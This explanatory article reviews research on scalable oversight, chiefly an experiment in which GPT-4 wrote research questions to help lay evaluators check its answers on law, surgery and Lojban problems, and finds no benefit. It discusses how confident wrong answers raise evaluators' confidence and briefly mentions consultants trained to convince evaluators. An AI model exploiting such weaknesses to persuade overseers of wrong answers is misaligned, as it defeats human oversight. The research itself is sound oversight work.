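# AI-written research guidelines for human evaluators, and when they help or mislead

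## Why human evaluators need help, and what a research guideline is

Companies that build language models rely on people to judge whether a model's answers are right. They use those judgments to train the model, rewarding some answers and discouraging others, and to test whether it is fit for use. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is hard to count on when the question comes from a field they have never studied.

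An evaluator with no medical training may have to check a model's answer to a question about surgery. The question describes a patient and offers two options, (A) and (B), and the model gives a page of fluent reasoning that ends in (A). The evaluator can follow every sentence and still have no idea whether a surgeon would agree. They would have the same problem with a question about contract law. Unless they accept the answer on trust or reject it on a hunch, they have to go online and try to find out whether it is right.

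A research guideline helps with that search. It is a question, written by a language model, that the evaluator can follow up to check the answer, such as what the standard treatment for a condition is or whether a certain kind of promise is enforceable. In what appears to be the only direct test of the idea, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave such questions to one group of evaluators but not to another, and found no overall benefit. They used a model from 2023, so their results may not hold for guidelines written by a current model.

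### Oversight when the model knows more

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. In *Scalable Oversight* (2024), the Google DeepMind researcher Bridgers describes the danger as a point past which people can no longer adequately supervise what models generate.

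Experiments on the problem usually involve an evaluator, who must decide whether an answer is right, and a consultant, the model whose answer the evaluator judges. In many earlier studies, researchers told the consultant to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so an evaluator who believed everything would score 50 percent, no better than chance. In open consultancy, the model picks the answer it will defend, and the evaluator sees that answer with the model's argument for it. This is closer to ordinary use, where the model also chooses its own answer and is usually right.

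Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, used it more strictly, to mean a consultant that developers train to convince evaluators. Recchia and colleagues used a consultant without that training, and they agree that a trained one would be harder to beat.

Knowing that the consultant is usually right exposes the evaluator to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and recall information that fits what one already believes, whatever the source of that belief. Automation bias can give the surgery evaluator an initial belief in (A), and confirmation bias can then lead them to give too much weight to a web page that agrees with some part of the model's argument. The ideal judge would start neutral and not know which answer the model favours. This is hard to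 arrange because the evaluator's task is to review the model's answer, and even an evaluator who has not seen it may guess what it would be.

The resulting error is usually called over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Bridgers's team built an AI fact-checking assistant and compared raters' accuracy with and without it. She explained that over-reliance can occur despite an overall gain in such an experiment, because raters may still do worse with the assistant than alone on the cases where the AI is wrong.

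### How a guideline differs from other help

One question in the guideline experiment shows the difference. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, a constructed language that almost nobody speaks. The two candidate sentences differed in one word, *klaku* in (A) and *krixa* in (B). The consultant wrote that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* means to scream, and chose (A).

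That reasoning is an explanation, an argument for one answer. A critique would point out a flaw in it, such as a word the consultant got wrong. Retrieved evidence would be the entry for *krixa* in an online Lojban dictionary, given to the evaluator to read. The research guideline was "What is the exact translation of 'krixa' in Lojban?", which the model marked as high priority. From this, the evaluator knows what to look up but still has to find a source and the translation.

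(Research guidelines have nothing to do with "evaluation guidelines" in the sense of rating instructions, the rules that tell raters how to score an answer.)

An evaluator who has only the consultant's explanation can check the model's claims only against what the model wrote. A guideline is meant to help the evaluator check them against dictionaries, textbooks and statutes that the model did not write. For example, a person who knows nothing of Lojban may not realise that the whole problem depends on two words, which a model can easily point out. There is also some reason to prefer help that doesn't include a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI fact-checker's explanations, confidence and labels led to over-reliance, while search results and evidence alone led to more appropriate trust.

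Whoever picks the questions can shape what the evaluator finds. Evaluators in the experiment aimed for about 20 minutes of research on each problem, so time spent on one question left less for the others. A guideline can be accurate, neutral in tone and easy to answer, and still use up time on a point that was never in doubt. If the consultant has overlooked the fact that decides a contract case, questions about the facts it did mention will only lead the evaluator to confirm those facts. The risk seems greater when the same model acts as consultant and writes the questions, as in this experiment, because it may miss the same things both times.

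### People and a model together, in 2022

Early evidence suggested that evaluators might not need anything so structured. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with an unreliable language model. They based the design on Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching proposal. In sandwiching, researchers choose tasks where the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, then measure how well ordinary people do with the model's help. They use the experts' answers only to mark the results.

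Participants did two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY, without a search engine. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge at school, university or professional level. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading them in full.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
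| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on both tasks, and beat unaided people by a larger margin. The participants credited the way they questioned the model. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole problem, and they reset the conversation to keep the model from repeating itself. In one transcript, about a restriction in a land deed, the participant asks what a negative covenant is, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and only then asks the full question. This is close to what a research guideline provides, except that the person thought of the questions and the model answered them.

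The study was small, and the researchers did not overstate its results. Each of the two tasks had results from only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who had outscored the model without help, because the study assumed that participants lacked something the model could supply. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not happen in real oversight. They were overconfident as well. On the MMLU questions where their pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

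### What the transcripts showed later

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for the source of the gain. On MMLU, longer conversations went worse than short ones, which is not what one might expect if careful questioning had produced the gain. Conversations that ended in a correct answer contained 4.52 human turns on average, against 5.60 for those that ended in a wrong one (p = .013). Each additional turn was associated with roughly 7 percent lower odds of a correct answer. People who reset the conversation at least once, which cross-examination depends on, were also less likely to answer correctly. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was wider, at 3.61 turns against 5.80. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the study, adds that accuracy was highest when the participant did not write to the model at all.

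They suggest these numbers reflect a simple strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and defer to the model if they don't. Either way, the conversation is short. The turn counts can't prove this, because hard questions make people both talk longer and err more, which alone could produce the pattern. For the same reason, the counts can't show that questioning the model was useless.

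Still, a rough calculation, which neither team made, suggests that this strategy could account for much of the improvement without anyone evaluating an argument. MMLU questions have four options. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, an unaided score of 57.2 percent means that they know about 43 percent of the answers. If they answer those questions themselves and accept the model's answers on the rest, where it is right 57.2 percent of the time, they would score about 76 percent. The observed score was 75.4 percent. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people always know when they know an answer, and that the model does as well on questions that stump people as on the others, which is generous.

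QuALITY had no such pattern. Correct and incorrect answers followed conversations of almost the same length, 4.53 and 4.54 human turns, and the replication found no significant difference either. This is unsurprising, since people can't already know the answer to a question about a story they haven't had time to read. The strategy therefore can't explain why people with the model did so well on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people and the model may have contributed different skills. The methods participants described in their notes may also help explain the result. Several involved getting a quotation or a telling keyword from the model and searching the story for it. The story gave participants a text outside the model to check against, which research guidelines are also supposed to provide.

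On factual questions, answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest stops helping as models improve. The gain over the model alone comes only from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. In the rough calculation above, that gain is about 18 points. If the model's accuracy rises to 95 percent and the people stay the same, it falls to about two. If the model comes to know everything its evaluators know, the gain is zero, and the evaluators cannot recognise any of the model's remaining errors from memory.

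Recchia and colleagues tested something close to that situation in a preliminary experiment, where 192 people chatted with a model about law, medicine and Lojban. The researchers chose questions that lay people would be unlikely to answer much better than chance. Participants got 71 percent of their answers right, compared with 75 percent for the model on its own.

### The deference baseline

Any kind of help can be judged against the deference baseline, which is the accuracy an evaluator would get by always accepting the consultant's answer. For the test of research guidelines, the researchers chose 48 questions so that the consultant was right on 36. Always accepting its answer therefore scores 75 percent without any research. Participants knew only that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", but that is enough to make deference an obvious policy.

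Comparing a method with unaided people can make it look much better than it is. Someone who guesses between two options gets about 50 percent right. If that person sees the consultant's answers and accepts every one, their accuracy rises by 25 points. But on the 12 questions where the consultant is wrong, which are the only ones where oversight could have helped, their accuracy falls from about half to zero.

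Beating the baseline means catching more wrong answers than one throws away right ones. Write *p* for the consultant's accuracy, *h* for the share of its wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, and *f* for the share of its right answers that the evaluator rejects by mistake. With two options per question, the evaluator's accuracy is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*,

which exceeds *p* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a consultant that is right on 36 of 48 questions, the evaluator has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. For a consultant that is right 95 percent of the time the figure is 19.

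Suppose an evaluator catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. If the consultant is right 75 percent of the time, the evaluator judges 80 percent of answers correctly, compared with 75 percent from accepting every answer. If the consultant is right 95 percent of the time, the same evaluator judges 88 percent correctly and would have done better to accept everything.

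## How a model turns an answer into questions to research

Guidelines can help an evaluator beat the deference baseline only if they direct the search to where the answer might be wrong, but the model writes them without information about whether it is wrong. Their usefulness therefore depends heavily on how the request to the model is worded.

Recchia and colleagues revised their prompt several times and printed the final version in an appendix. They do not give a reason for each instruction, but most of the reasons are easy to infer, because each instruction rules out a kind of question that would waste an evaluator's time.

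### The prompt, step by step

To get the consultant's answer, the researchers gave gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, the problem and its two options, and asked it to think aloud and finish with a single letter. They then pasted the problem and the model's whole response into a second prompt for the same model.

Including the whole response lets the model write questions about particular steps in the argument. If it were given only the letter (A), it could write general questions about Lojban or surgery, but it would have no information about which facts the consultant relied on.

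Next, the researchers warn the model that the assistant's claims "may be true, or they may be false" and that the assistant may have overlooked key information. Without the warning, a model could treat confident reasoning as established fact. If the consultant had misdiagnosed a patient, for example, the model might ask how surgeons treat a disease the patient doesn't have. The warning is also neutral. Telling the model to look for mistakes would probably have led it to raise doubts about sound answers too, and three quarters of the answers were sound.

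The instructions ask the model for exactly six questions. Evaluators had about 20 minutes per problem, which leaves a little over three minutes for each question, so a longer list would have helped little. The drawback of a fixed number is that some problems depend on a single fact, and the model still has to come up with five more questions.

After each question, the model adds a priority label and a short reason for it. The prompt includes two examples. One question is low priority because the assistant is probably right, though the point is worth checking. The other is high priority because the model is especially unsure about the point and the choice between (A) and (B) depends on it. The labels help evaluators decide where to start when they can't tell which question matters most.

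The high-priority sample combines doubt with importance, but a model may be confident and wrong about a fact that decides the case. The samples don't make clear which label such a fact should get. Labels also become less helpful if the model gives the same one to most of its questions. On the 12 problems the consultant got wrong, the model marked two to five of the six questions as high priority.

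The researchers also told the model to ask about anything in the problem that the consultant had not mentioned but that might matter. Without this instruction, the questions would tend to follow the consultant's own argument. However, the researchers had added irrelevant details to the law and surgery problems so that participants could not find the originals online. A good answer ignores those details, but the instruction could easily have led the model to ask about them. The researchers do not report whether this happened.

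Two restrictions begin with "Please ONLY include". One limits the model to questions whose answers could help decide between (A) and (B), which excludes questions about general background. The other limits it to questions that the evaluator can answer by searching the internet. This excludes questions that need an expert's judgement, such as whether a court would find a promise reasonable.

The patients and contracts in the problems are invented, so no website covers them. The guidelines can help the evaluator look up the general rule, but the evaluator has to apply it to the case without their help.

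The model must also phrase each item as a question. A statement such as "*krixa* does not mean scream" would be a critique, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to trust it, as with the original answer. Evaluators saw the six questions below the consultant's answer, with a note asking them to take the questions seriously and follow any that seemed useful. The list then stayed fixed, so the model could not suggest a better question based on what the evaluator found.

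### The Lojban example

The funeral sentence, whose two translations differ only in *klaku* (A) and *krixa* (B), shows what the prompt produced. The model's six questions, in paraphrase, were these:

| Question | Label | Can the answer separate (A) from (B)? |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does *klaku* mean? | High | Yes, only (A) contains the word |
| What exactly does *krixa* mean? | High | Yes, only (B) contains the word |
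| Does the opening phrase mean "At the funeral, I"? | Medium | No, both options contain it |
| Does the construction around the verb mean "can only"? | Medium | No, both options contain it |
| Is there a more accurate translation than either option? | Low | No, the evaluator must choose one of the two |
| Could nuance or idiom in Lojban affect the translation? | Low | Only if it concerns *klaku* or *krixa* |

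An evaluator needs diagnostic questions, ones likely to turn up different findings depending on whether the answer being tested is right or wrong. The questions about *klaku* and *krixa* are diagnostic, but the one about the opening phrase is not, because a mistake there would count equally against both translations. An evaluator who finds the phrase correct has confirmed part of the consultant's answer but has no more reason to prefer (A).

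So at least three of the six questions break the instruction to include only those that bear on the choice. The priority labels are better than the list, since the model rated only the two diagnostic questions as high priority. But it still rated the questions about both shared phrases above the one about nuance. Its reason for checking the opening phrase was that the assistant seemed confident about it but it was worth verifying. That is a reason to wonder whether the phrase is correct, but not a reason to think it affects the choice.

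Even the two diagnostic questions need some care, because "cry" in English can mean either weep or shout. Recchia and colleagues show part of a screen recording in which a participant, apparently working without AI help, searches for both words on Google. The results include a Lojban dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as someone who "cries out/yells/howls" and is "a crier". A reader who looked up only *krixa* might take this as support for (B), so the reader also has to look up *klaku* and work out which kind of crying suits a funeral. None of the guidelines mentions the double meaning. The question about nuance comes closest, but the model gave it a low priority.

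The recording also suggests that some people don't need a guideline. The participant found the two words by comparing the options and put them into a single search. A guideline helps more when the deciding point isn't visible on the page, which may be true in a contract case.

The researchers do not state whether the consultant was right about the funeral sentence, but we can infer it from their data. The consultant got three Lojban problems wrong, and a table of expert reviews lists five, four and three high-priority questions for those problems. The funeral problem has two, so it can't be one of the three, and (A) must be the correct answer. The only complete set of guidelines printed in the paper therefore belongs to an answer that needed no correcting, which limits what the example can show. The guidelines that mattered most for oversight were those for the 12 wrong answers, where experts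 judged only about 40 percent of the questions likely to help.

### One model in both roles

gpt-4-0613 wrote both the answers and the guidelines, but the second prompt attributes the answer to "an AI assistant" without identifying it as the model's own work. Recchia and colleagues describe the aim as helping participants evaluate the model's "own claims" with its own assistance. Using the same model for both tasks suits the problem of scalable oversight, because if the model under review is the most capable one available, no better model can write the questions.

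A model may overlook the same thing twice, and AI agents that do safety research carry a similar risk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make these agents' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. The paper does not measure this effect in research guidelines.

This probably matters more for some kinds of error than others. A model can write a question about what *krixa* means even if it can't answer it, because it only has to identify where the two options differ. If the consultant had mistranslated the word, the model could still have written the question that exposed the mistake.

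A contract problem might instead depend on a rule that certain promises must be in writing. If the consultant learned the rule but failed to apply it, a second look at the problem might bring it up. If the consultant never learned the rule, nothing would prompt a question about whether the promise was written down, either from the consultant or from a guideline writer with the same gaps. Recchia and colleagues did not test guidelines from a different model, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a second model would have helped.

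### Splitting a claim into subquestions

Fact-checking researchers had been turning claims into questions for several years before this experiment. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of background material for fact-checkers to read before starting work: a relevant Wikipedia passage, the Wikipedia pages on the people and things mentioned in the claim, and a question-answering brief, which splits the claim into questions and answers them. The question-answering brief made crowdworkers more accurate, but unlike a research guideline, it gave them answers as well as questions.

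Some of the necessary questions come directly from the claim, while others require outside knowledge. Suppose a politician claims that a mayor cut the school budget in her first year. A literal subquestion is whether the budget fell that year. An implied one is whether the previous mayor had already approved the cut. The claim doesn't mention this, but the answer may determine whether the claim is misleading.

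*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022), the paper behind the ClaimDecomp dataset, measured how well models could reproduce questions written by human annotators. The best model given just the claim and its context recovered more than 70 percent of the literal questions but only 18 percent of the implied ones. A version also given the fact-checkers' justification for their verdict recovered about half of the implied questions.

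These models were small by present standards, and the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The gap is still informative because implied questions resemble the ones Recchia and colleagues wanted when they asked about facts that the consultant had not mentioned. The models did better when given the justification, which suggests that such questions are much easier to think of with knowledge of how the case turned out, which a guideline writer doesn't have.

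The same paper found that generating several questions as one sequence worked better than generating them separately. A likely reason is that the earlier questions are in the model's input when it generates each new one. This fits Recchia and colleagues' decision to request all six questions at once.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, built a larger collection of 4,568 real claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim comes with questions, answers supported by web pages, and a written explanation of how the evidence leads to the verdict. The annotators worked in several rounds to avoid insufficient evidence, questions that make no sense without their context, and evidence published after the claim. Their agreement on verdicts reached a kappa of 0.619, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people sometimes came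 to different conclusions even when they had questions and evidence.

Generated questions are hard to score. A common method counts the words a question shares with one written by a person, but two good questions may share few words. *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking* (2022) notes that BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used scores of this kind, match human judgements of question quality poorly.

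The organisers of a yearly competition based on AVeriTeC later moved away from this kind of scoring. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the organisers scored questions by word matching in 2024. In 2025 they used a language model to measure how much of the reference evidence a system had recovered, and counted a correct verdict only if the evidence passed a threshold. Writing questions became optional, and systems that do write them do so after retrieving documents, to help assess the claim against each piece of evidence.

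An automatic system can sensibly search widely before it writes its questions. A person with 20 minutes can't read hundreds of pages, so the model has to write the guidelines before any evidence is gathered, when it has less to base them on.

### Questioning the argument

Splitting an answer into claims helps an evaluator check whether each one is true. An answer can still be wrong if its claims are all true but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Critical questions help an evaluator test the reasoning. They come from the study of argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, each with its own set of questions. If an answer argues from expert opinion, for instance, the evaluator can ask whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree.

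*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed having language models write critical questions about any argumentative text. It tested the idea on arguments from the 2016 US election debates and found that many of the models' questions were not critical. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) defines the task as exposing the assumptions behind an argument's premises and challenging the inference drawn from them. It provides about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and compares 11 models, none of which were shown examples.

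The 12th Workshop on Argument Mining held a competition on the task in 2025. The winning system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), used two small open-source models, one to write many candidate questions and the other to select the most relevant. Recchia and colleagues describe no such selection step, though judging from the Lojban list, one might have helped. A second model that removed any question about text shared by both options could have cut the list from six to four.

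Critical questions don't always make good research guidelines. Deciding whether an analogy holds or a premise is strong enough usually takes judgement, and an evaluator without the expertise to judge the answer may not be able to judge its assumptions either. The prompt allows only questions that an evaluator can answer online, which would rule out many critical questions. The most useful ones would be about something specific, such as whether a legal rule has an exception that the consultant didn't consider.

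### Recent measurements of question quality

*You Really Didn't Get That?* (September 2026) gives some idea of how often models write usable questions. Eight models wrote questions to test whether a reader understands indirect and playful Chinese online comments. Human annotators reviewed 6,395 of them and kept 4,392 (68.7 percent) without substantive changes. They judged another 343 repairable and removed the remaining 1,660, about a quarter.

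These were test questions with answer options and an answer key, so some of their faults, such as a wrong key, could not occur in a research guideline. A guideline can also have faults of its own. For example, a reviewer of test questions might well keep the question about the opening phrase of the funeral sentence, because it is clear and has a definite answer, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between (A) and (B).

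The same difficulty affects work on questions for education. *Reflecting in the Reflection* (2026) used a language model instead of human raters to compare pairs of generated questions on clarity, relevance, depth and overall quality. It followed the common recommendation that the judge be more powerful than the models it judges. This may be impossible when the strongest available model wrote the questions.

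In the paper, a question has depth if it encourages reflection and doesn't simply call for a fact or a yes or no. "What does *krixa* mean?" is a poor question by that standard, but it was one of the two most useful in its set. These scores therefore can't replace a test of research guidelines, and no published work appears to have measured how well current models write them.

### Handing the research to a model

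Recchia and colleagues tried two ways of having a model research the questions as well as write them. Neither did better than simply asking a model for the answer. They report these attempts only in the extended version of their paper and give no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how close either came.

For one attempt, they fine-tuned a model on the work of their two most accurate participants, both of whom had researched the problems without AI help. To do this, they had to convert the participants' screen recordings to text. An early method was meant to detect each change on the screen and describe what the user had done. It captured only 24 to 30 percent of the events in three test videos, and most of the events it reported were wrong.

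The researchers then simplified the task by dropping frames that looked the same as the one before and using GPT-4o mini to transcribe the web address and page content from the rest. The resulting text contains only two kinds of event, navigating to a page and reading it. The researchers considered this text much better but had no formal measure of its accuracy.

The printed example begins with the participant looking for a 20-minute timer, then lists Google's suggestions for a half-typed search, including lottery results and the television show *Love Island*. The search for *klaku* and *krixa* comes after that, followed by more than 200 further events. The text used to train the model shows which pages the participant opened and what was on them, but much less about why the participant trusted one page over another. That judgment may be what made these two people so accurate.

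The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 such records. The fine-tuned model then wrote new ones for 362 two-option questions, 222 of them medical and 140 about Lojban. It did not go online, so it invented the searches and pages in these records. The researchers had some reason to think this might work, since earlier studies had found that models can do better when they simulate running a program. They gave the invented research to the original GPT-4o and asked for a verdict, using several different prompts. None of the prompts beat asking GPT-4o directly. An imagined dictionary page can contain only what the model already believes about a word, so we can learn little from this attempt about what real searches would add.

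The other attempt did use real searches. It adapted the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 to check the facts in long answers. The modified version worked as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, received a problem with its two options and wrote a small number of subquestions, each with a one-sentence answer. The subquestions had to bear on the choice and the answers had to be checkable online.
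2. A further prompt removed answers that were opinions or that a Google search could not verify.
3. SAFE broke each remaining answer into small factual statements, searched Google for them, and classed each one as supported, unsupported or irrelevant.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the problem, the subquestions and the search findings, and gave a verdict.

The first step's requirements are similar to those in the guideline prompt. An important difference is that Claude had to supply an answer with each question, and the searches tested that answer. If Claude left out a fact that decided the case, the verdict could be wrong even if the searches confirmed everything it had written.

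Automated research has done better on other material. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, which has four possible verdicts. GPT-4o alone reached 53.2 percent accuracy, while InFact, which used the same model with a store of collected web articles, reached 72.4 percent. But gathering evidence did not always help. GPT-4o mini scored 46.8 percent alone, while Papelo, built on the same model, scored 41.5 percent.

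The kind of problem probably explains much of why InFact improved results and the modified SAFE pipeline didn't. Many AVeriTeC claims concern particular events or statistics that a model may never have seen but can find in a news article. A surgery problem describes an invented patient, and the model may already know every general fact that a search would return. Its mistake may be in how it applies those facts to the patient, which a search can't correct.

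## The experiment that gave evaluators guidelines

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants saw a model's answer to a hard problem, spent about 20 minutes checking it online themselves, and then judged whether it was right. Half of them also had six research guidelines for each answer. The comparison measures what guidelines add for someone who already has the model's answer and reasoning and a search engine.

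### The people and the problems

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. All of them had completed a miniature version of the task, and the researchers had judged them prompt, committed and cooperative. In the preliminary experiment, people had spent a median of seven minutes on each question without internet access. For this experiment, the researchers wanted more committed participants who had more time and could check outside sources.

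Each person worked through 48 problems over several weeks and was paid at least $840. At 20 minutes per problem, that is 16 hours of research. Most participants were well educated but new to the subjects. The background figures cover 116 people, including ten who worked without AI help. At least 88 had a university degree, 16 had professional experience in medicine, ten had professional experience in law, and three had learned a constructed language. The rules let participants have someone else do the task, and at least one did.

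The experiment used 12 problems each in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The law problems came from a guide to the American bar exam and the surgery problems from a textbook of cases. One Lojban expert wrote the translation problems and another checked them. In each field, the consultant (gpt-4-0613) was right on nine problems and wrong on three. The correct option was (A) exactly half the time, both when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, so favoring one letter could not help anyone.

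### What participants did

For each problem, participants used a slider to rate how likely each option was before seeing the consultant's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. The guideline group read the guidelines with the answer, before the second rating. Participants recorded their screens throughout, and the instructions forbade ChatGPT and similar systems.

The guideline group could ignore any of the questions, so the experiment tests the effect of offering guidelines. The researchers do not report how many questions people followed, and working through all six could have a different effect.

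Before collecting the data, the researchers registered three predictions. They expected the guideline group to judge more problems correctly, give the correct answers a higher final probability, and show a larger rise in that probability from the first rating to the last.

A final rating counted as correct if it gave the right option more than 50 percent, and as half correct at exactly 50 percent. Because this treats 55 percent and 99 percent alike, the researchers also used log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the right option. A rating of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 75 percent about 1.1, and 99 percent about 4.6. A rating of 1 percent has log-odds of about −4.6, so this measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Since 0 and 100 percent would give infinite values, the researchers replaced them with 1 and 99 percent.

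### No gain from the guidelines

None of the three predictions came true:

| Measure | Guideline group | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | .19 |
| Final log-odds on the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | .13 |
| Gain in log-odds, first rating to last | 1.00 | 1.17 | .09 |

All three differences go against the guidelines, but none is significant at the usual .05 level. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may look because all three measures come from the same ratings.

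Converted back from average log-odds, the probability that participants gave the right option began at about 54 percent in both groups, close to guessing. It ended at about 79 percent in the control group and about 76 percent in the guideline group. Participants in both groups learned a good deal from the consultant's answer and their research together, and the guidelines did not add to what they learned.

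### What a null result can rule out

A nonsignificant result does not by itself show that guidelines have no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that researchers who want to support that kind of conclusion should decide what size of effect would matter and then test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

When the researchers were planning the experiment's size, a simulation suggested that 106 people would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 48. That would have been a large practical success. An evaluator could achieve it by catching four of the consultant's 12 errors without rejecting any of its right answers.

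*Saying ‘no’ with confidence* describes using a confidence interval to see which effects a result rules out. Recchia and colleagues do not report an interval for the difference in accuracy, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. With about 53 people in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 percentage points worse with guidelines to 1 point better. An improvement of 8 points is far outside that interval, and even 2 points, or one extra problem in 48, looks unlikely.

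The experiment was more precise than this planning figure suggested because participants' scores were close together, with standard deviations of 6 points in the guideline group and 4 in the control group.

This precision applies to similar people judging the same 48 problems. In the researchers' main regression, the problems differed much more than the people did, with a spread of 0.85 in log-odds compared with 0.29. Guidelines might have had more chance to help on another set of problems, especially since the consultant was wrong on only 12 of these. We also can't infer from the interval what better guidelines would do.

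### Why a second analysis found slight harm

The researchers had also registered a secondary analysis, a regression that used the individual ratings instead of each person's average. In simplified form, it was

log-odds on the correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁(group) + *b*₂(time) + *b*₃(group × time) + background + person + topic + problem.

Here *b*₂ is the control group's gain from the first rating to the last, and *b*₃ is the difference between the guideline group's gain and the control group's. The control group gained 1.17, and the guideline group gained 0.16 less (p = .010). The odds on the correct answer therefore rose by a factor of about 3.2 in the control group and about 2.7 in the guideline group.

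This result is consistent with the primary analysis, where the same comparison of gains gave p = .09. The two analyses estimate almost the same difference, 0.17 and 0.16, but with different degrees of certainty.

The primary analysis compares the average gains of 106 people, using one number per person. The regression uses more than 9,000 ratings from 97 people, leaving out nine who did not answer the background questions. It accounts for differences in people's overall confidence and in the difficulty of the problems, but not for differences in how much people gain from the answer and the research. If those gains do differ between people, 48 ratings from one person provide less independent evidence than the regression assumes.

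*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) recommends random slopes for this kind of design. These terms let an effect vary from person to person. The regression that Recchia and colleagues print has none. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a paper on eye movements, explains that leaving out random slopes produces too many false positives if the effect varies between people, while including all of them can make real effects harder to detect if that variation is very small.

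The differences in gain here do not seem small. The regression gives the control group's average gain a standard error of 0.043, but individual gains in that group had a standard deviation of 0.51, which for about 53 people implies a standard error of 0.07. The regression therefore seems to understate the uncertainty, and p = .09 is probably the better guide. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the regression without the background questions, which let them include all 106 people, but this check did not change how the regression treats differences in gain.

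The regression was still worth running, and the researchers had committed to it in advance. Together, the two analyses give good evidence that these guidelines don't produce a useful gain, and weak evidence that they cause a small loss.

Medical, legal and constructed-language experience made no significant difference in the regression, and neither did native-level English. This is only weak evidence about whether expertise helps, because few participants had any, and a nurse's training, for example, would have been relevant to only 12 of the 48 problems.

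### The gap appeared during the research

The middle rating makes it possible to separate the effect of reading from the effect of research. When the researchers compared the middle rating with the last one, the guideline group gained 0.21 less than the control group (p < .001, with the same reason for caution). Subtracting this stage from the whole gives an approximate breakdown:

| Gain in log-odds on the correct answer | Control group | Guideline group |
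|---|---|---|
| From reading the answer, with or without guidelines | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| From online research | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Total | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Reading the guidelines did no visible harm. The evaluators who read them were, if anything, slightly ahead when they began their research, but they then learned less from it, even though guidelines are meant to make research more productive.

About two thirds of the control group's gain came during the research, but this doesn't show that the group was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The consultant was right on three quarters of the problems, so anyone who simply became more confident in its answers after 20 minutes would, on average, move towards the correct option. To see whether participants could tell the difference, we have to look at the problems where the consultant was wrong.

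### Research raised confidence in wrong answers

On those problems, participants in both groups became, on average, more confident in the consultant's incorrect answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it for 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

Participants showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In an exploratory regression, the control group's log-odds on the consultant's answer rose by 0.72 more when the answer was right than when it was wrong (p < .001). This difference was 0.22 smaller in the guideline group (p = .028), or about 0.50. The researchers explain that both groups moved equally far towards wrong answers, but the guideline group moved less towards right ones.

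They show the size of these movements only in a graph, but we can estimate it from the printed numbers. Let *R* be the average movement towards the consultant's answer when it is right and *W* the movement when it is wrong. A movement towards a wrong answer is a movement away from the correct one, so the average gain on the correct answer is

¾*R* − ¼*W*.

For the control group, the gain is 1.17 and *R* − *W* is 0.72. For the guideline group, the corresponding numbers are 1.00 and 0.50. Solving for *R* and *W* gives:

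| Rise in log-odds on the consultant's answer, first rating to last | Control group | Guideline group |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| Consultant wrong | 1.26 | 1.25 |

These values are approximate, but the nearly identical ones in the bottom row fit the researchers' description. For someone who starts at 50 percent, a rise of 1.26 leads to 78 percent confidence in a wrong answer, and a rise of 1.98 leads to 88 percent confidence in a right one.

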